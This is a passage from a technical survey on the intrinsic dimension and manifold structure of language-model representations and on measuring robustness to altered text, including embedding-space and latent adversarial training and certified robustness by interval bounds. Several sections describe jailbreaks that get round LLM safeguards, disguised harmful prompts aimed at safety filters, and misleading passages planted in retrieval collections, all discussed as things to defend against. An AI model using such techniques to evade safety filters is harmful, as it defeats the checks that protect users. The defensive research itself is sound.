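Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, passed texts of about 300 tokens through RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, and treated each text's vectors as a sample from a separate manifold. They joined the vectors into a tree with the smallest total length. For $n$ points on a $d$-dimensional manifold, this length grows in proportion to $n^{1-1/d}$, so they could estimate $d$ by comparing the tree lengths of samples of different sizes.

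Most human texts in English had an estimated dimension between 9 and 10, while texts generated by the models of the time had one of about 8. This difference is slight, since doubling the number of vectors lengthens the tree connecting them by 86% in 9.5 dimensions and by 83% in 8. Even so, a detector based on estimated dimension caught 40% of GPT-3.5's texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones, which was better than the general-purpose detectors it was compared with. Later work found that the difference diminishes for newer models, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

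The estimates also vary by language. Tulchinskii and colleagues estimate about 9 for most European languages and about 7 for Chinese and Japanese. *Counter Turing Test (CT²)* (2024) reports 6 to 7 for Hindi.

Studies disagree on whether intrinsic dimension varies with genre. Tulchinskii and colleagues found nearly the same dimension for Wikipedia articles (9.5), Reddit stories (9.2) and Stack Exchange answers (9.6). *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2026) compared many more genres across 172,750 texts and found clear differences. Scientific and technical texts averaged 7.5 to 8, news and encyclopedic texts 8 to 9, and essays, opinion and fiction 9 to 10.5. The order was almost the same with RoBERTa and two newer models, so the choice of model does not explain the differences. The earlier study had no scientific texts, which may be why it found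 little difference between genres, though it also put fiction slightly below Wikipedia, the reverse of the later study's order.

Pedashenko and colleagues describe genre as a stronger influence than language difficulty, but their figures hardly support this. They also measured 189 texts, each in elementary, intermediate and advanced versions. The average rose from 9.5 for the elementary versions to 12.5 for the advanced ones, a difference as large as the whole range between genres.

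The estimated dimension seems to track variety of wording. It is higher for texts with a diverse vocabulary and lower for repetitive ones, and it stays about the same when changes to a text destroy its meaning but keep its pattern of repetition. In tests by Tulchinskii and colleagues, random tokens gave the highest dimension and a single repeated token gave one of the lowest, so a high dimension does not show that a text makes sense.

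Neither study shows that a text's vectors lie on a manifold, and 300 points reveal little about the fine structure of a 9-dimensional cloud. Ten times as many points would bring neighbours only about 23% closer together, so the method measures the cloud at practically one scale. Pedashenko and colleagues contrast the local dimension of about 10 with a linear dimension of about 60, and take this as a sign of strong curvature. However, they infer the 60 rather indirectly, from a correlation that peaks when they keep the 60 main directions of variance.

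### How dimension changes from layer to layer

Studies of the second kind examine the shape that many texts form together and how it changes across the layers. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, worked mainly with proteins and images. Proteins are a useful comparison because, like text, they are sequences of discrete units, drawn from about 20 amino acids. The researchers averaged the vectors of each protein into one point and estimated the dimension of the resulting set of points with the two-neighbour estimator. In three models of increasing size, the dimension rose to a peak of about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the layers. It then fell to between 5 and 7 for many layers and rose again at the end. Image models had a similar early peak, but the dimension afterwards fell only to about 22.

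In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) examined five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three collections of text and recorded each layer's vector at the last token, the only one that can contain information about the whole sequence. The intrinsic dimension of these vectors was on the order of 10, although the space they lie in has 4,096 dimensions. It peaked in the early or middle layers, usually between about the 7th and the 20th of 32.

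This peak appears to depend on the model having learned something about language. It was absent before training, grew during training, and largely disappeared when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words. Random tokens gave a high dimension in the single-text study, but that study measured how vectors vary within a text rather than across many texts. Random tokens scatter the vectors within a text because the words are unrelated. Across many texts, a model that cannot make sense of the context may produce last vectors that depend on little more than the last few words, so they vary in fewer ways.

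Mabrok pooled the vectors of all tokens from many passages, about 1,800 per layer, in six smaller models. The estimated intrinsic dimension peaked between 19 and 22 in every model, although the vectors had 768 to 2,048 coordinates.

| Study | What each point represents | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Tulchinskii and colleagues | one token of a single text | 9–10 (human), about 8 (generated) |
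| Pedashenko and colleagues | one token of a single text | 7.5–10.5, depending on genre |
| Valeriani and colleagues | one whole protein | 20–32 at the peak, then 5–7 |
| Cheng and colleagues | the end of a 20-token text | of the order of 10 |
| Mabrok | one token from any of many passages | 19–22 at the peak |

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* argues that the rise in estimated dimension in the early layers cannot reflect a rise in true dimension. Nearly all the components of a network are Lipschitz maps, which stretch distances by at most a fixed factor and so cannot increase the dimension of a set. Stretching or folding a rubber sheet, for example, leaves it two-dimensional. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three language models tested, so the paper concludes that the estimates do not track the true dimension even in relative terms.

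For language models, this argument is weaker than it looks, because the theorem concerns a layer that computes each new vector only from the corresponding old one. In a language model, the vector at the last token also depends on earlier positions. All 20-token texts that end in "the" have the same last vector before the first layer, but they can all have different last vectors after it. If we treat the inputs as continuous, the set of possible lists of vectors for a whole text still cannot rise in dimension, but the set of possible last vectors can.

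Dimension estimates also depend on scale, because the estimators cannot detect structure smaller than the distance between neighbouring points. A ribbon narrower than that distance appears one-dimensional, while a wider one appears two-dimensional. A rise in the estimate can therefore be informative even where the strict dimension stays the same.

The paper's measurements help explain the rise. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, so their ratios get closer to 1. If a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances of 1 and 1.1, the estimated dimension is about 10. Adding 1 to both distances raises the estimate to about 20. Across the layers, the estimates rise and fall with how evenly the variance is spread over directions. But even a perfect estimate could not show that the representations form a manifold, because a figure eight has dimension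 one, like a circle, but is not a manifold.

### Curves and loops for single concepts

Better evidence of smooth structure comes from studies of single concepts. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that representations of the days of the week and the months of the year are arranged in circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The circles also play a part in computation, since altering a model's representation on the circle affects its answer when it works out which day comes a given number of days after another.

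*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model's inner layers represent the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a curve. The model compares this count with the line's width by twisting such curves relative to one another, and interventions confirmed that the model uses these curves. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a theory of why such shapes arise. It argues that the angle between the vectors representing two values of a concept may encode the length of the shortest path between those values along the concept's manifold.

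If that is right, distance along a concept's curve has the meaning that the third premise requires, and on-manifold robustness is well defined for this one concept, character counting. Distance along the counting curve is measured in characters, whereas the latent codes used for images have no natural unit. Moving ten characters along the curve should bring the line break ten characters closer, and a tester can check whether it does.

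The values are still discrete. There are seven days of the week, and character counts are whole numbers, so the smooth curve is partly an interpolation. There are enough character counts for a curve to summarize them well, but many different curves could pass through the seven points for the days.

Even if the representations of one concept form a manifold, those of all texts may not. Suppose that every text mentioned a day of the week and had some degree of politeness, and that the representation added the two contributions. The vectors would then form a cylinder, which is a manifold, with the day setting the position around it and politeness the position along it. But most texts mention no day. Their vectors lie on a line, and the vectors of texts that do mention a day form a cylinder around it. With thousands of concepts, each absent from most texts, the vectors form a vast number of pieces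 of different dimensions, with singularities where pieces meet. The evidence for concept manifolds thus fits a stratified space at least as well as a single smooth surface.

### One smooth surface or many pieces

Mabrok's central hypothesis nevertheless is that all the vectors a given layer can produce lie on a single smooth, compact, connected manifold of far lower dimension than the space around it. He also assumes that the token embeddings lie on the initial layer's manifold, although the test by Robinson and colleagues counts against this. Mabrok acknowledges the test and says that his work is about the later layers, but he keeps the assumption about token embeddings in his hypothesis.

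Taken literally, the hypothesis is hard to refute, because a real model's vectors form a finite set and the hypothesis doesn't limit how much the manifold bends or how large its volume is. Mabrok measures how well small neighbourhoods fit a flat space and finds that very little variance is left over. This is only weak support for smoothness, because a handful of points always fits some flat space exactly, and with 1,800 points in about 20 dimensions the neighbours are far apart.

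The theory also conflicts with his own measurements. He describes each layer as a diffeomorphism, a smooth map with a smooth inverse, from one manifold to the next. Such a map preserves dimension, but by one of his two estimators, the dimension falls from a peak of 23–30 to 11–17 in the last layer.

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) assume only that the vectors lie near a smooth manifold within each sufficiently small neighbourhood of similar meanings. They call this "deliberately weaker than a global manifold claim" and cite the results on token embeddings as their reason. Strictly speaking, a space in which every small neighbourhood is a manifold is itself a manifold, so their claim is weaker only if it allows exceptions. They do allow some, mentioning small unions of manifolds and stratified families.

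Their experiments concern training. They extracted a small number of dominant directions from the models' activations as a stand-in for the tangent directions. These captured more of the training signal than the same number of directions at right angles to them. This shows that a few directions matter most locally, but not that they fit together into a smooth surface.

Li and Sarwate (2025) also favour a stratified space, in which the dimension depends on the kind of text. In *Manifold Bandits*, McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026) cite their observation that density and dimension differ from region to region, and avoid assuming a smooth global manifold. To choose training problems for a language model, they sorted the problems into a tree according to the model's inner representations. They keep splitting a region until it has a low estimated dimension and is connected, or until no worthwhile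 clusters remain. This is a practical way to find regions of similar texts, but it cannot rule out singularities. A figure eight would pass, since it is connected and one-dimensional.

The local or stratified view is the safer assumption on the present evidence. It fits the differences between regions and the behaviour of single concepts, and it does not depend on whether the token embeddings are smooth. But no study described here formally tests the inner layers for singularities, so the smooth view could still be correct for those layers.

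### Global and local distances

If the smooth view is right, a robustness measure could use one distance for all texts. Mabrok's candidate is the Fisher metric, which measures a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities for the next token. If $p$ is the list of these probabilities and $W$ the matrix that turns a final-layer vector into a score for each token, a small step δ has the squared length

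$$\delta^{\top} W^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\big) W\, \delta.$$

With only two possible tokens, the length is $\sqrt{p_1 p_2}$ times the change in the gap between their scores. A step that changes the gap by 0.1 therefore has a length of 0.05 when both tokens are equally likely, but only 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%.

Fisher distance can describe what a model does, but using it to test the same model would be circular. By definition, a step that is short by this measure changes the model's probabilities very little, so every model would look robust to small changes. If a model ignores the word "not", the Fisher distance between a sentence and its negation is zero, although the right answer has changed. The distance could be taken from a second, more reliable model, but it would still reflect only the next token. After "The film was bad. In my" and "The film was good.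 In my", the next word is almost certainly "opinion", so the two texts would be close together despite their opposite verdicts.

A changed output is also not always an error. In Mabrok's models, the scores of the top two tokens were within 0.5 of each other at 40% to 51% of positions, which means the first token was at most about 1.65 times as probable as the second. A small change in the final layer can easily reverse their order, and often both continuations are acceptable.

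Under the local view, straight-line distance is usable, but only over short ranges. Bernas and colleagues use a standard formula that relates the straight-line distance $t$ between two points to the distance $r$ along the surface:

$$t^2 \approx r^2 - \frac{\kappa}{12}\, r^4,$$

where κ is the square of the curvature in the direction of travel. On a circle of radius 1, where κ is 1, two points 0.5 apart along the circle are about 0.495 apart in a straight line, as the formula predicts. For opposite points, the true straight-line distance is 2, but the formula gives 1.32. Bernas and colleagues accordingly limit their results to distances that are small compared with the reach, and nobody knows the reach of a language model's representations.

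A local measure would need a separate radius ε for each region, small enough to avoid sharp bends and singularities. An average over regions would mix radii that are not comparable, and a score for scientific abstracts might not predict a score for short stories. There may be no meaningful distance between texts in different regions, such as a terse headline and a chatty paraphrase of it.

Under either view, almost no point in a perturbation ball corresponds to any text. Someone who can only enter text therefore has to search among texts. Distance in an inner layer is useful for ranking those texts, even if the points between them have no meaning.

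## What happens when embeddings are perturbed anyway?

Training a language model with small continuous changes to its embeddings often makes it more accurate or more robust, even though the changed vectors don't correspond to any text. This improvement is the main practical evidence against dismissing perturbation balls for language.

The method is the adversarial training that works on images, applied to token embeddings instead of pixels. If $E(x)$ is the list of embeddings for a text $x$ with the right answer $y$, training looks for the weights θ that solve

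$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(E(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximization searches the ball for the worst perturbation, as attacks on images do. The outer minimization adjusts the weights so that even this perturbation does little harm. In practice, training alternates between a few steps that change δ to raise the loss and one step that changes θ to lower it.

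One could instead train on texts with some words replaced, but finding the most damaging replacements is much harder. A 20-word sentence with 50 permitted substitutes for each word has about $10^{34}$ versions, and there is no gradient between them to guide the search. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) works with embeddings because a word's vector, unlike the word itself, can change by an infinitesimal amount. The disadvantage is that the objective keeps the original answer for every vector in the ball, even if one of them belongs to an antonym.

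The line example shows how this can help even if inputs never leave the line. Ordinary training never corrects the weight $k$. Suppose that the loss for a positive point with score $s$ is $\log(1+e^{-s})$. The worst perturbation of length ε lowers the score by $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+k^2}$, so the inner maximum is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-x_1+\varepsilon\sqrt{1+k^2}}\right).$$

With $ε = 0.1$, the adversarial loss at the nearest positive point is 0.51 for $k=0$ and 0.98 for $k=10$, while the ordinary loss is 0.47 for both. Adversarial training therefore pushes $k$ towards zero, much as a penalty on large weights would. Both are regularisers, changes to training that favour simpler or smoother solutions and need only better results to justify them.

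A regulariser can also help with words outside the ball. Suppose we train a classifier with a straight boundary on only "good" and "bad" from the four invented film-review words. Many boundaries separate these two words, including the vertical line where the first coordinate is 0.9, which wrongly puts "decent" with the criticism. If we add the regulariser with an ε of 0.18, about half the distance between the two words, practically the only boundary left is the line midway between them. This line puts "decent" with the praise, although "decent" is 0.64 from "good". But the improvement depends on where the words are. If "decent" were at (0.5, 0) instead of (0.5, 0.4), the same training would wrongly put it with the criticism.

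### Early gains in accuracy

The 2016 paper reported the best results then known on several sentiment and topic classification tasks. It also used a variant called virtual adversarial training, which penalises any change in the network's own output and so works on unlabelled texts.

*FreeLB* (2019) applied a more efficient version to BERT and RoBERTa. On GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, it raised the overall score of the smaller BERT model from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the larger RoBERTa model from 88.5 to 88.8. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, RoBERTa reached 78.81%, which the paper reports as a gain of 1.25 points. The gain was only 0.38 points over the 78.43% published with RoBERTa's code.

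These improvements are modest and were measured on unaltered text. They suggest that the perturbations help a model learn, but they don't show that it performs any better on altered text.

### An explanation from the dimension of each layer

Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered images, but it can slightly improve accuracy on text. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, attribute the difference to the dimension of the data in each layer.

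Their paper first appeared as *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024), and this version gives examples of the contrast. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, adversarial training improves robustness by about 40% and lowers accuracy by 8%. On AG News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, it improves robustness by about 10% and raises accuracy by 1%. The language models in this comparison are encoders, such as BERT and RoBERTa, which read a whole text at once and mostly serve to classify or compare texts. Decoders, such as Llama, write text one token at a time. (The 2025 abstract describes the effect on encoders more cautiously, as a minimal loss of accuracy.)

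The explanation relies on what Altinisik and colleagues call the manifold conjecture. In their version, training a network on examples off the manifold makes it more robust, while training it on examples from the manifold makes it more accurate. If perturbed embeddings stay closer to the manifold than perturbed pixels do, encoders should gain accuracy and image classifiers should gain robustness.

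The second half of the conjecture is doubtful as a general rule. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, training with on-manifold examples made a network much less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Stutz and colleagues report that such training improves accuracy, but they tested it on other datasets, such as images of letters and clothing.

To measure how far altered inputs leave the manifold, Altinisik and colleagues approximate the manifold in each layer by a flat space. It contains the $k$ directions in which that layer's vectors vary most. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $U$ and $h$ is a vector in the layer, rescaled to a standard mean and variance, the part of $h$ outside the flat space is

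$$e = h - UU^{\top}h.$$

The length of $e$ is the projection error, and an input counts as off-manifold if this error exceeds a chosen threshold. They also estimate each layer's intrinsic dimension with the two-neighbour method and divide it by the number of coordinates in the layer. They expected a low ratio to go with a large error, because a manifold with few dimensions leaves more directions in which an input can move off it.

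| Type of model | Models | Dimension relative to width, from early to late layers | Projection error of altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | BERT, RoBERTa | falls | rises |
| Decoder | Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral | rises | highest in early layers |
| Image classifier | ViT, DeiT, VGG-13 | rises | highest in early layers |

The two measurements agree with few exceptions, so an encoder's last layer would be a good place to look for off-manifold examples, unlike its token embeddings.

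This pattern supports the explanation less than it appears to, because the proportion of directions that lead off the manifold barely changes between layers when the intrinsic dimension is low in all of them. Suppose the intrinsic dimension fell from 20 to 10 in layers with 768 coordinates, the width of the smaller BERT model. The share of a random perturbation's squared length that lies off the manifold would rise only from 97.4% to 98.7%. Almost any continuous perturbation leaves such a manifold, whichever layer it is applied to.

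The projection errors also come from different kinds of alteration. Altinisik and colleagues perturbed pixels for the image classifiers and replaced words for the encoders. The altered texts are still real texts, whereas adversarial training uses vectors that no text produces. The decoder results suggest that the kind of alteration does not fully explain the difference in errors, because the decoders also received altered text but behaved like the image classifiers.

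Another possible cause is the vector that Altinisik and colleagues measured. In the encoders, it belongs to a special token at the start of every text, which collects information for the classifier. This token has the same embedding in every text, so replaced words can affect its vector only gradually, as it passes through the layers. They mention this gradual change to explain why most of the decoders and image classifiers have their largest error slightly after the first layer. It could also explain why the error grows with depth in encoders, regardless of dimension.

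### Training at the last layer

Altinisik and colleagues turn their explanation into a method called SMAAT (scalable manifold-aware adversarial training). It perturbs the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension instead of the embeddings:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(h_l(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the vector that the network computes up to layer $l$ and $g$ is the rest of the network. In the encoders, the chosen layer was always the last. They perturbed the vector that enters the final classifier, and trained only the classifier while leaving the rest of the network as it was.

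This saves time, because each search for a bad perturbation passes through one layer instead of all of them. The 2024 version reports that SMAAT needs 25–33% of the processor time of standard adversarial training, but the 2025 abstract reports a 25–33% reduction in time, which is a much smaller saving.

The next table gives the 2024 version's results for news items and two collections of reviews. The first figure in each pair is the accuracy on unaltered texts, and the second is the average robust accuracy against three programs that replace words. FreeLB++, a successor to FreeLB, perturbs the embeddings. DNE (Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble) also perturbs them continuously, but only within a region spanned by the embeddings of a word's synonyms and those synonyms' own synonyms.

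| Model and texts | Ordinary training | Synonym regions (DNE) | Embedding balls (FreeLB++) | Last layer (SMAAT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 94.5 / 34.2 | 94.1 / 40.0 | 95.1 / 47.1 | 94.6 / 73.5 |
| BERT, IMDB | 92.2 / 8.7 | 90.0 / 23.1 | 93.2 / 32.6 | 92.2 / 67.4 |
| BERT, Yelp | 97.0 / 8.0 | 94.0 / 36.1 | 95.6 / 10.6 | 97.0 / 75.9 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 94.7 / 30.5 | 94.9 / 53.0 | 95.6 / 55.8 | 94.6 / 76.9 |
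| RoBERTa, IMDB | 94.0 / 3.8 | 94.2 / 30.6 | 94.3 / 18.1 | 93.5 / 72.9 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 97.9 / 15.7 | 96.8 / 57.9 | 97.0 / 39.9 | 98.0 / 82.6 |

Perturbing the embeddings improved accuracy on AG News and IMDB but reduced it on Yelp. It always improved robustness, though by only 2.6 points for BERT on Yelp. SMAAT improved robustness by 39 to 69 points and hardly changed accuracy, which is less surprising given that it can change only the final classifier.

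Altinisik and colleagues also applied adversarial training to BERT at eight different depths. On Yelp, robustness increased with depth while accuracy stayed about the same. When they applied it only at the last layer of an image classifier and of Llama 2, robustness was about the same as after ordinary training. These results are the best evidence for their explanation, which correctly predicts both where the method works and where it fails.

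They report similar advantages in two other applications. Safety filters are classifiers that detect harmful requests to a language model. Altinisik and colleagues tested them on harmful prompts with text added to disguise them. On a collection called AdvBench, ordinary training and FreeLB++ both detected 0% of these prompts with all three encoders tested, while SMAAT detected 97.5% to 100%. On the larger HH-RLHF collection, the gap was sometimes small:

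| Filter | Ordinary training | FreeLB++ | SMAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 26.4% | 48.5% | 51.6% |
| RoBERTa | 0.3% | 34.0% | 96.8% |
| DistilBERT | 6.5% | 34.1% | 39.5% |

These detection rates cover only harmful prompts. A filter that flagged any prompt with strange added text would do well on this test, but it would also block harmless prompts with strange endings.

The other application is retrieval, in which an encoder selects passages for a language model to use in its answer. After 50 misleading passages were added to the collection, the top ten results contained none of them for 26.1% of questions with ordinary training, 51.7% with FreeLB++ and 85.7% with SMAAT. Without those passages, FreeLB++ had the highest recall at 39.6%, compared with 36.4% for ordinary training and 34.9% for SMAAT.

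Remarkably, retraining only the final classifier can raise robust accuracy on Yelp from 8% to 76%. The tilt in the line example may explain this. If the last layer's vectors vary in only a few directions, ordinary training barely constrains the classifier's weights in the other directions, and replacing words may move a text's vector in those directions. Adversarial training at the last layer would correct those weights. This would be a success for the manifold hypothesis in a layer where smooth structure is at least plausible.

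Retraining may instead make errors harder to find without removing them. If the classifier only becomes more confident, a program that relies on changes in confidence to find errors may fail, even though the texts that would cause them still exist.

A fixed collection of altered texts avoids this problem because no program has to search for them. On one such collection, AdvGLUE, BERT scored 39.5% after ordinary training, 42.5% with FreeLB++ and 45.1% with SMAAT. RoBERTa scored 27.5%, 37.1% and 39.6%. The tasks differ from those in the earlier table, so the comparison is inexact, but SMAAT's gains of 5.6 and 12.1 points are probably a better guide to its value than the earlier gains of up to 69 points.

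### Protecting large language models

Large language models are decoders, so if Altinisik and colleagues are right, perturbing their embeddings or early layers should make them more robust. The usual aim is for the model to keep refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks, which use unusual wording or additions to get round its safeguards. Training on jailbreaks written as text is slow because each one requires a search among discrete tokens.

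In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) replace this search with perturbations of the embeddings, which they describe as orders of magnitude more efficient. Their method, CAT, combines two losses. One trains the model to behave safely when the embeddings of a harmful request are perturbed, and the other uses ordinary data to keep the model useful. A variant called CAPO doesn't need the ordinary data. They conclude that robustness to continuous perturbations "can extrapolate to discrete threat models", meaning to changes in actual text, but they don't claim that the protection always carries over or covers every textual change.

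Later work suggests that the embedding ball does not cover every relevant change to the text. *MixAT* (2025) adds some altered texts to the continuous perturbations. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), this is meant to improve on continuous training alone, and the running time stays comparable to that of CAT and CAPO. The altered texts would add little if the ball already represented every relevant change.

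*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the transfer. It analyses linear transformers, simplified language models that are easier to study mathematically, and adds a trainable embedding matrix so that training can perturb the embeddings. Training with a larger perturbation radius lowers a bound on the model's error when the original input is changed.

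The theorem links the embedding ball to robustness against changes in the input, a link the empirical results alone do not explain. But it applies to the simplified model, and a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller error. A larger radius is also not always better for real text, because a large enough ball includes texts with different right answers. The paper derives a new regulariser from the theory and tests the resulting method on six real language models against six common kinds of jailbreak.

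Other researchers perturb the inner layers, an approach called latent adversarial training. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) cites evidence that these layers contain rich information about meaning and behaviour, and that changing their vectors can steer a model's output. A perturbation there may therefore resemble a change in what a text means, even if no text produces exactly the resulting vector.

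*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that latent adversarial training requires more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness. It proposes training on abstract personality traits instead of specific harmful behaviours, and claims comparable robustness with a thousandth of the examples. If this is correct, a model can learn to resist harmful requests without training on the neighbourhood of any of them.

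### A training tool or a measure?

The perturbation ball might help in training because it approximates small changes to a text well. If so, robust accuracy within the ball would be a valid measure of a language model's robustness. But the ball might also help only as a regulariser, as dropout does. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training and often makes it more accurate, but people don't judge a finished network by how well it works with parts switched off.

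If the ball is a valid measure, a model that is more robust inside it should also be more robust to altered text, whatever the training method. A given radius should mean roughly the same thing for different models. Regions that match real synonyms more closely should give better protection against synonym replacement, and training should protect mainly against texts inside the ball. If the ball is only a regulariser, users will have to find the best radius by trial and error, and the best layer to perturb may be far from the text. Accuracy on unaltered text may improve, and training may protect against texts outside the ball or give no protection.

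The radii that Altinisik and colleagues used fit the regulariser view. For the same IMDB reviews, the last-layer radius was 0.8 for BERT and 0.03 for RoBERTa, about 27 times smaller. Some of this difference may reflect the scale of the vectors. Doubling every vector in a layer and halving the weights that act on it leaves a model's answers unchanged, but a ball of fixed radius then covers smaller changes relative to the vectors. Tuning the radius separately for each model compensates for this, but a radius can't be used to compare models unless their scales match.

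The results for synonym regions are also evidence against the ball as a measure. In the invented example, the triangle formed by "good", "great" and "decent" contains all three words of praise but not "bad", while any ball around "good" that contains the other two also contains "bad". Yet of the two methods that use synonym regions, DNE was more robust than FreeLB++ in only three of the six comparisons, and ASCC (Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination) in only one. The methods differ in other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the regions, but resembling real text more closely was evidently not enough to make a method consistently more robust.

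Some of the protection must extend beyond the ball, because a prompt with 20 added tokens has more coordinates than the original and so lies outside any ball around it. Drawing a ball around the longer prompt would require knowing how many tokens someone will add. If training around the original prompts protects a model against such additions, it does so by changing how the model responds more generally.

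The clearest failures are BERT on Yelp, where FreeLB++ raised robust accuracy only from 8.0% to 10.6%, and AdvBench, where detection of disguised prompts stayed at zero. They show that training on embedding perturbations can fail to protect against changes in text. They do not quite refute the embedding ball as a measure of robustness, because the 2024 study does not report how robust these models were within it. If they were not robust there either, a measure based on the ball would have correctly indicated their weakness. The networks of La Malfa and Kwiatkowska are somewhat stronger evidence against the measure, because training made their answers constant within such balls and they still did no better than guessing on negations, although the balls were very small.

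The theory from 2026 and the transfer reported by Xhonneux and colleagues are the best support for the ball as a measure, because they connect robustness in the embedding space with robustness to text. But both concern models trained on embedding perturbations. Such training could improve both kinds of robustness even if one predicts the other poorly in models trained differently. One could test this by training some copies of a language model on embedding perturbations, some on altered texts and some on neither, then ranking all of them by each kind of robustness. If the rankings agreed even among the copies that had never trained on perturbed embeddings, that would be some evidence that the ball is a valid measure.

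## Which measures of robustness suit text?

A tester can avoid most of the problems with perturbation balls by starting from a set of real texts instead of a distance. The tester picks texts whose right answers are clear and counts how often the model gives those answers. The available measures differ in where the texts come from, whether they use the model's worst result or its average, and whether anyone can prove the result.

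### Lists of permitted replacements

The simplest way to get such a set is to give each word a list of allowed replacements. Suppose a review has ten words, and each word can either stay or change to one of four others. With five options per word there are $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, versions of the review. The classifier passes only if it gets all of them right. Its score on $n$ test texts $x_j$ with right answers $y_j$ is

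$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(\tilde x)=y_j \ \text{ for all } \tilde x \text{ with } \tilde x_i\in S(x_j,i)\big],$$

where $S(x_j,i)$ is the list for the $i$-th word, including the word itself. This is robust accuracy with a list in place of the ball.

Real reviews have far more versions. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) count a median of $10^{31}$ per film review in the IMDB collection and a maximum of $10^{271}$. At a million versions per second, checking every version of the median review would take about $3\times10^{17}$ years.

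They base their lists on the eight nearest neighbours of each word, within a distance limit. The word vectors for this step come from the counter-fitting method of Mrkšić and colleagues, which pushes words with opposite meanings apart. A language model then removes replacements that would make the text much less probable. Distance between embeddings is therefore still used, but only to draw up the list, and the classifier uses different vectors.

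### Covering every combination at once

Interval bound propagation replaces the search with a calculation. It starts with the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the vectors of all the words on a list. In the invented example of four film-review words, if "great" and "decent" are the permitted replacements for "good", the box runs from 0.5 to 1.1 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 0.4 in the second. The box leaves out "bad", which a ball that reaches "decent" would include.

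The method then calculates, for each unit in the next layer, the lowest and highest values that any point in the box could produce. A weighted sum is lowest when each input with a positive weight is at the lower end of its range and each input with a negative weight is at the upper end. The lowest and highest values form a new box, and the calculation continues layer by layer to the output. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for any other, no combination of replacements can change the answer.

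The method can fail to certify a classifier that makes no mistakes. Suppose a classifier outputs "praise" when the two coordinates add up to more than 0.8. The sums are 1 for "good", 1.2 for "great", 0.9 for "decent" and 0.5 for "bad", so the classifier gets every word right. But the lowest sum in the box is 0.5, at the corner (0.5, 0), where there is no word.

Jia and colleagues reduce this problem by training a layer that transforms the word vectors before the box is drawn around them. If the transformation in the example made the sum itself a coordinate, the permitted words would range from 0.9 to 1.2, and the certificate would succeed. They train the rest of the network to suit the method as well, by minimising

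$$(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}+\kappa\, u,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss, $u$ is the upper bound on the loss over all permitted versions, and κ sets the balance. Training begins with shrunken boxes and gradually widens them.

The table gives accuracy when an attacker chooses the replacements. In SNLI, the second task, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

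| Training | IMDB reviews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 41% |
| With altered texts added | 35% | 71% |
| With interval bounds | 75% | 75% |

Adding altered texts works almost as well as interval bounds on SNLI but much worse on IMDB. The likely reason is length. The attacker in SNLI can change only one of two short sentences, so a sample of altered texts covers more of the possibilities. (As with any attack, these figures are estimates from above. Jia and colleagues report that the networks trained with interval bounds are also provably robust on a large fraction of the test texts.)

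A box around every list includes versions in which every word has changed, which is too strict for a test that permits, say, three typing errors. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, therefore use a different starting shape. Let $x_0$ be the original text as a vector and $p_1,\dots,p_M$ the texts with exactly one substitution. For up to δ substitutions, the corners of the shape are $x_0$ and the points

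$$x_0+\delta\,(p_m-x_0).$$

Substitutions at δ different positions add up to $x_0+\sum_m(p_m-x_0)$. This is the average of the δ corresponding corners, so it lies inside the shape. With fewer than δ substitutions, $x_0$ fills the remaining places in the average. However, each corner lies δ times as far from $x_0$ as the corresponding single substitution, in a region that may contain no text.

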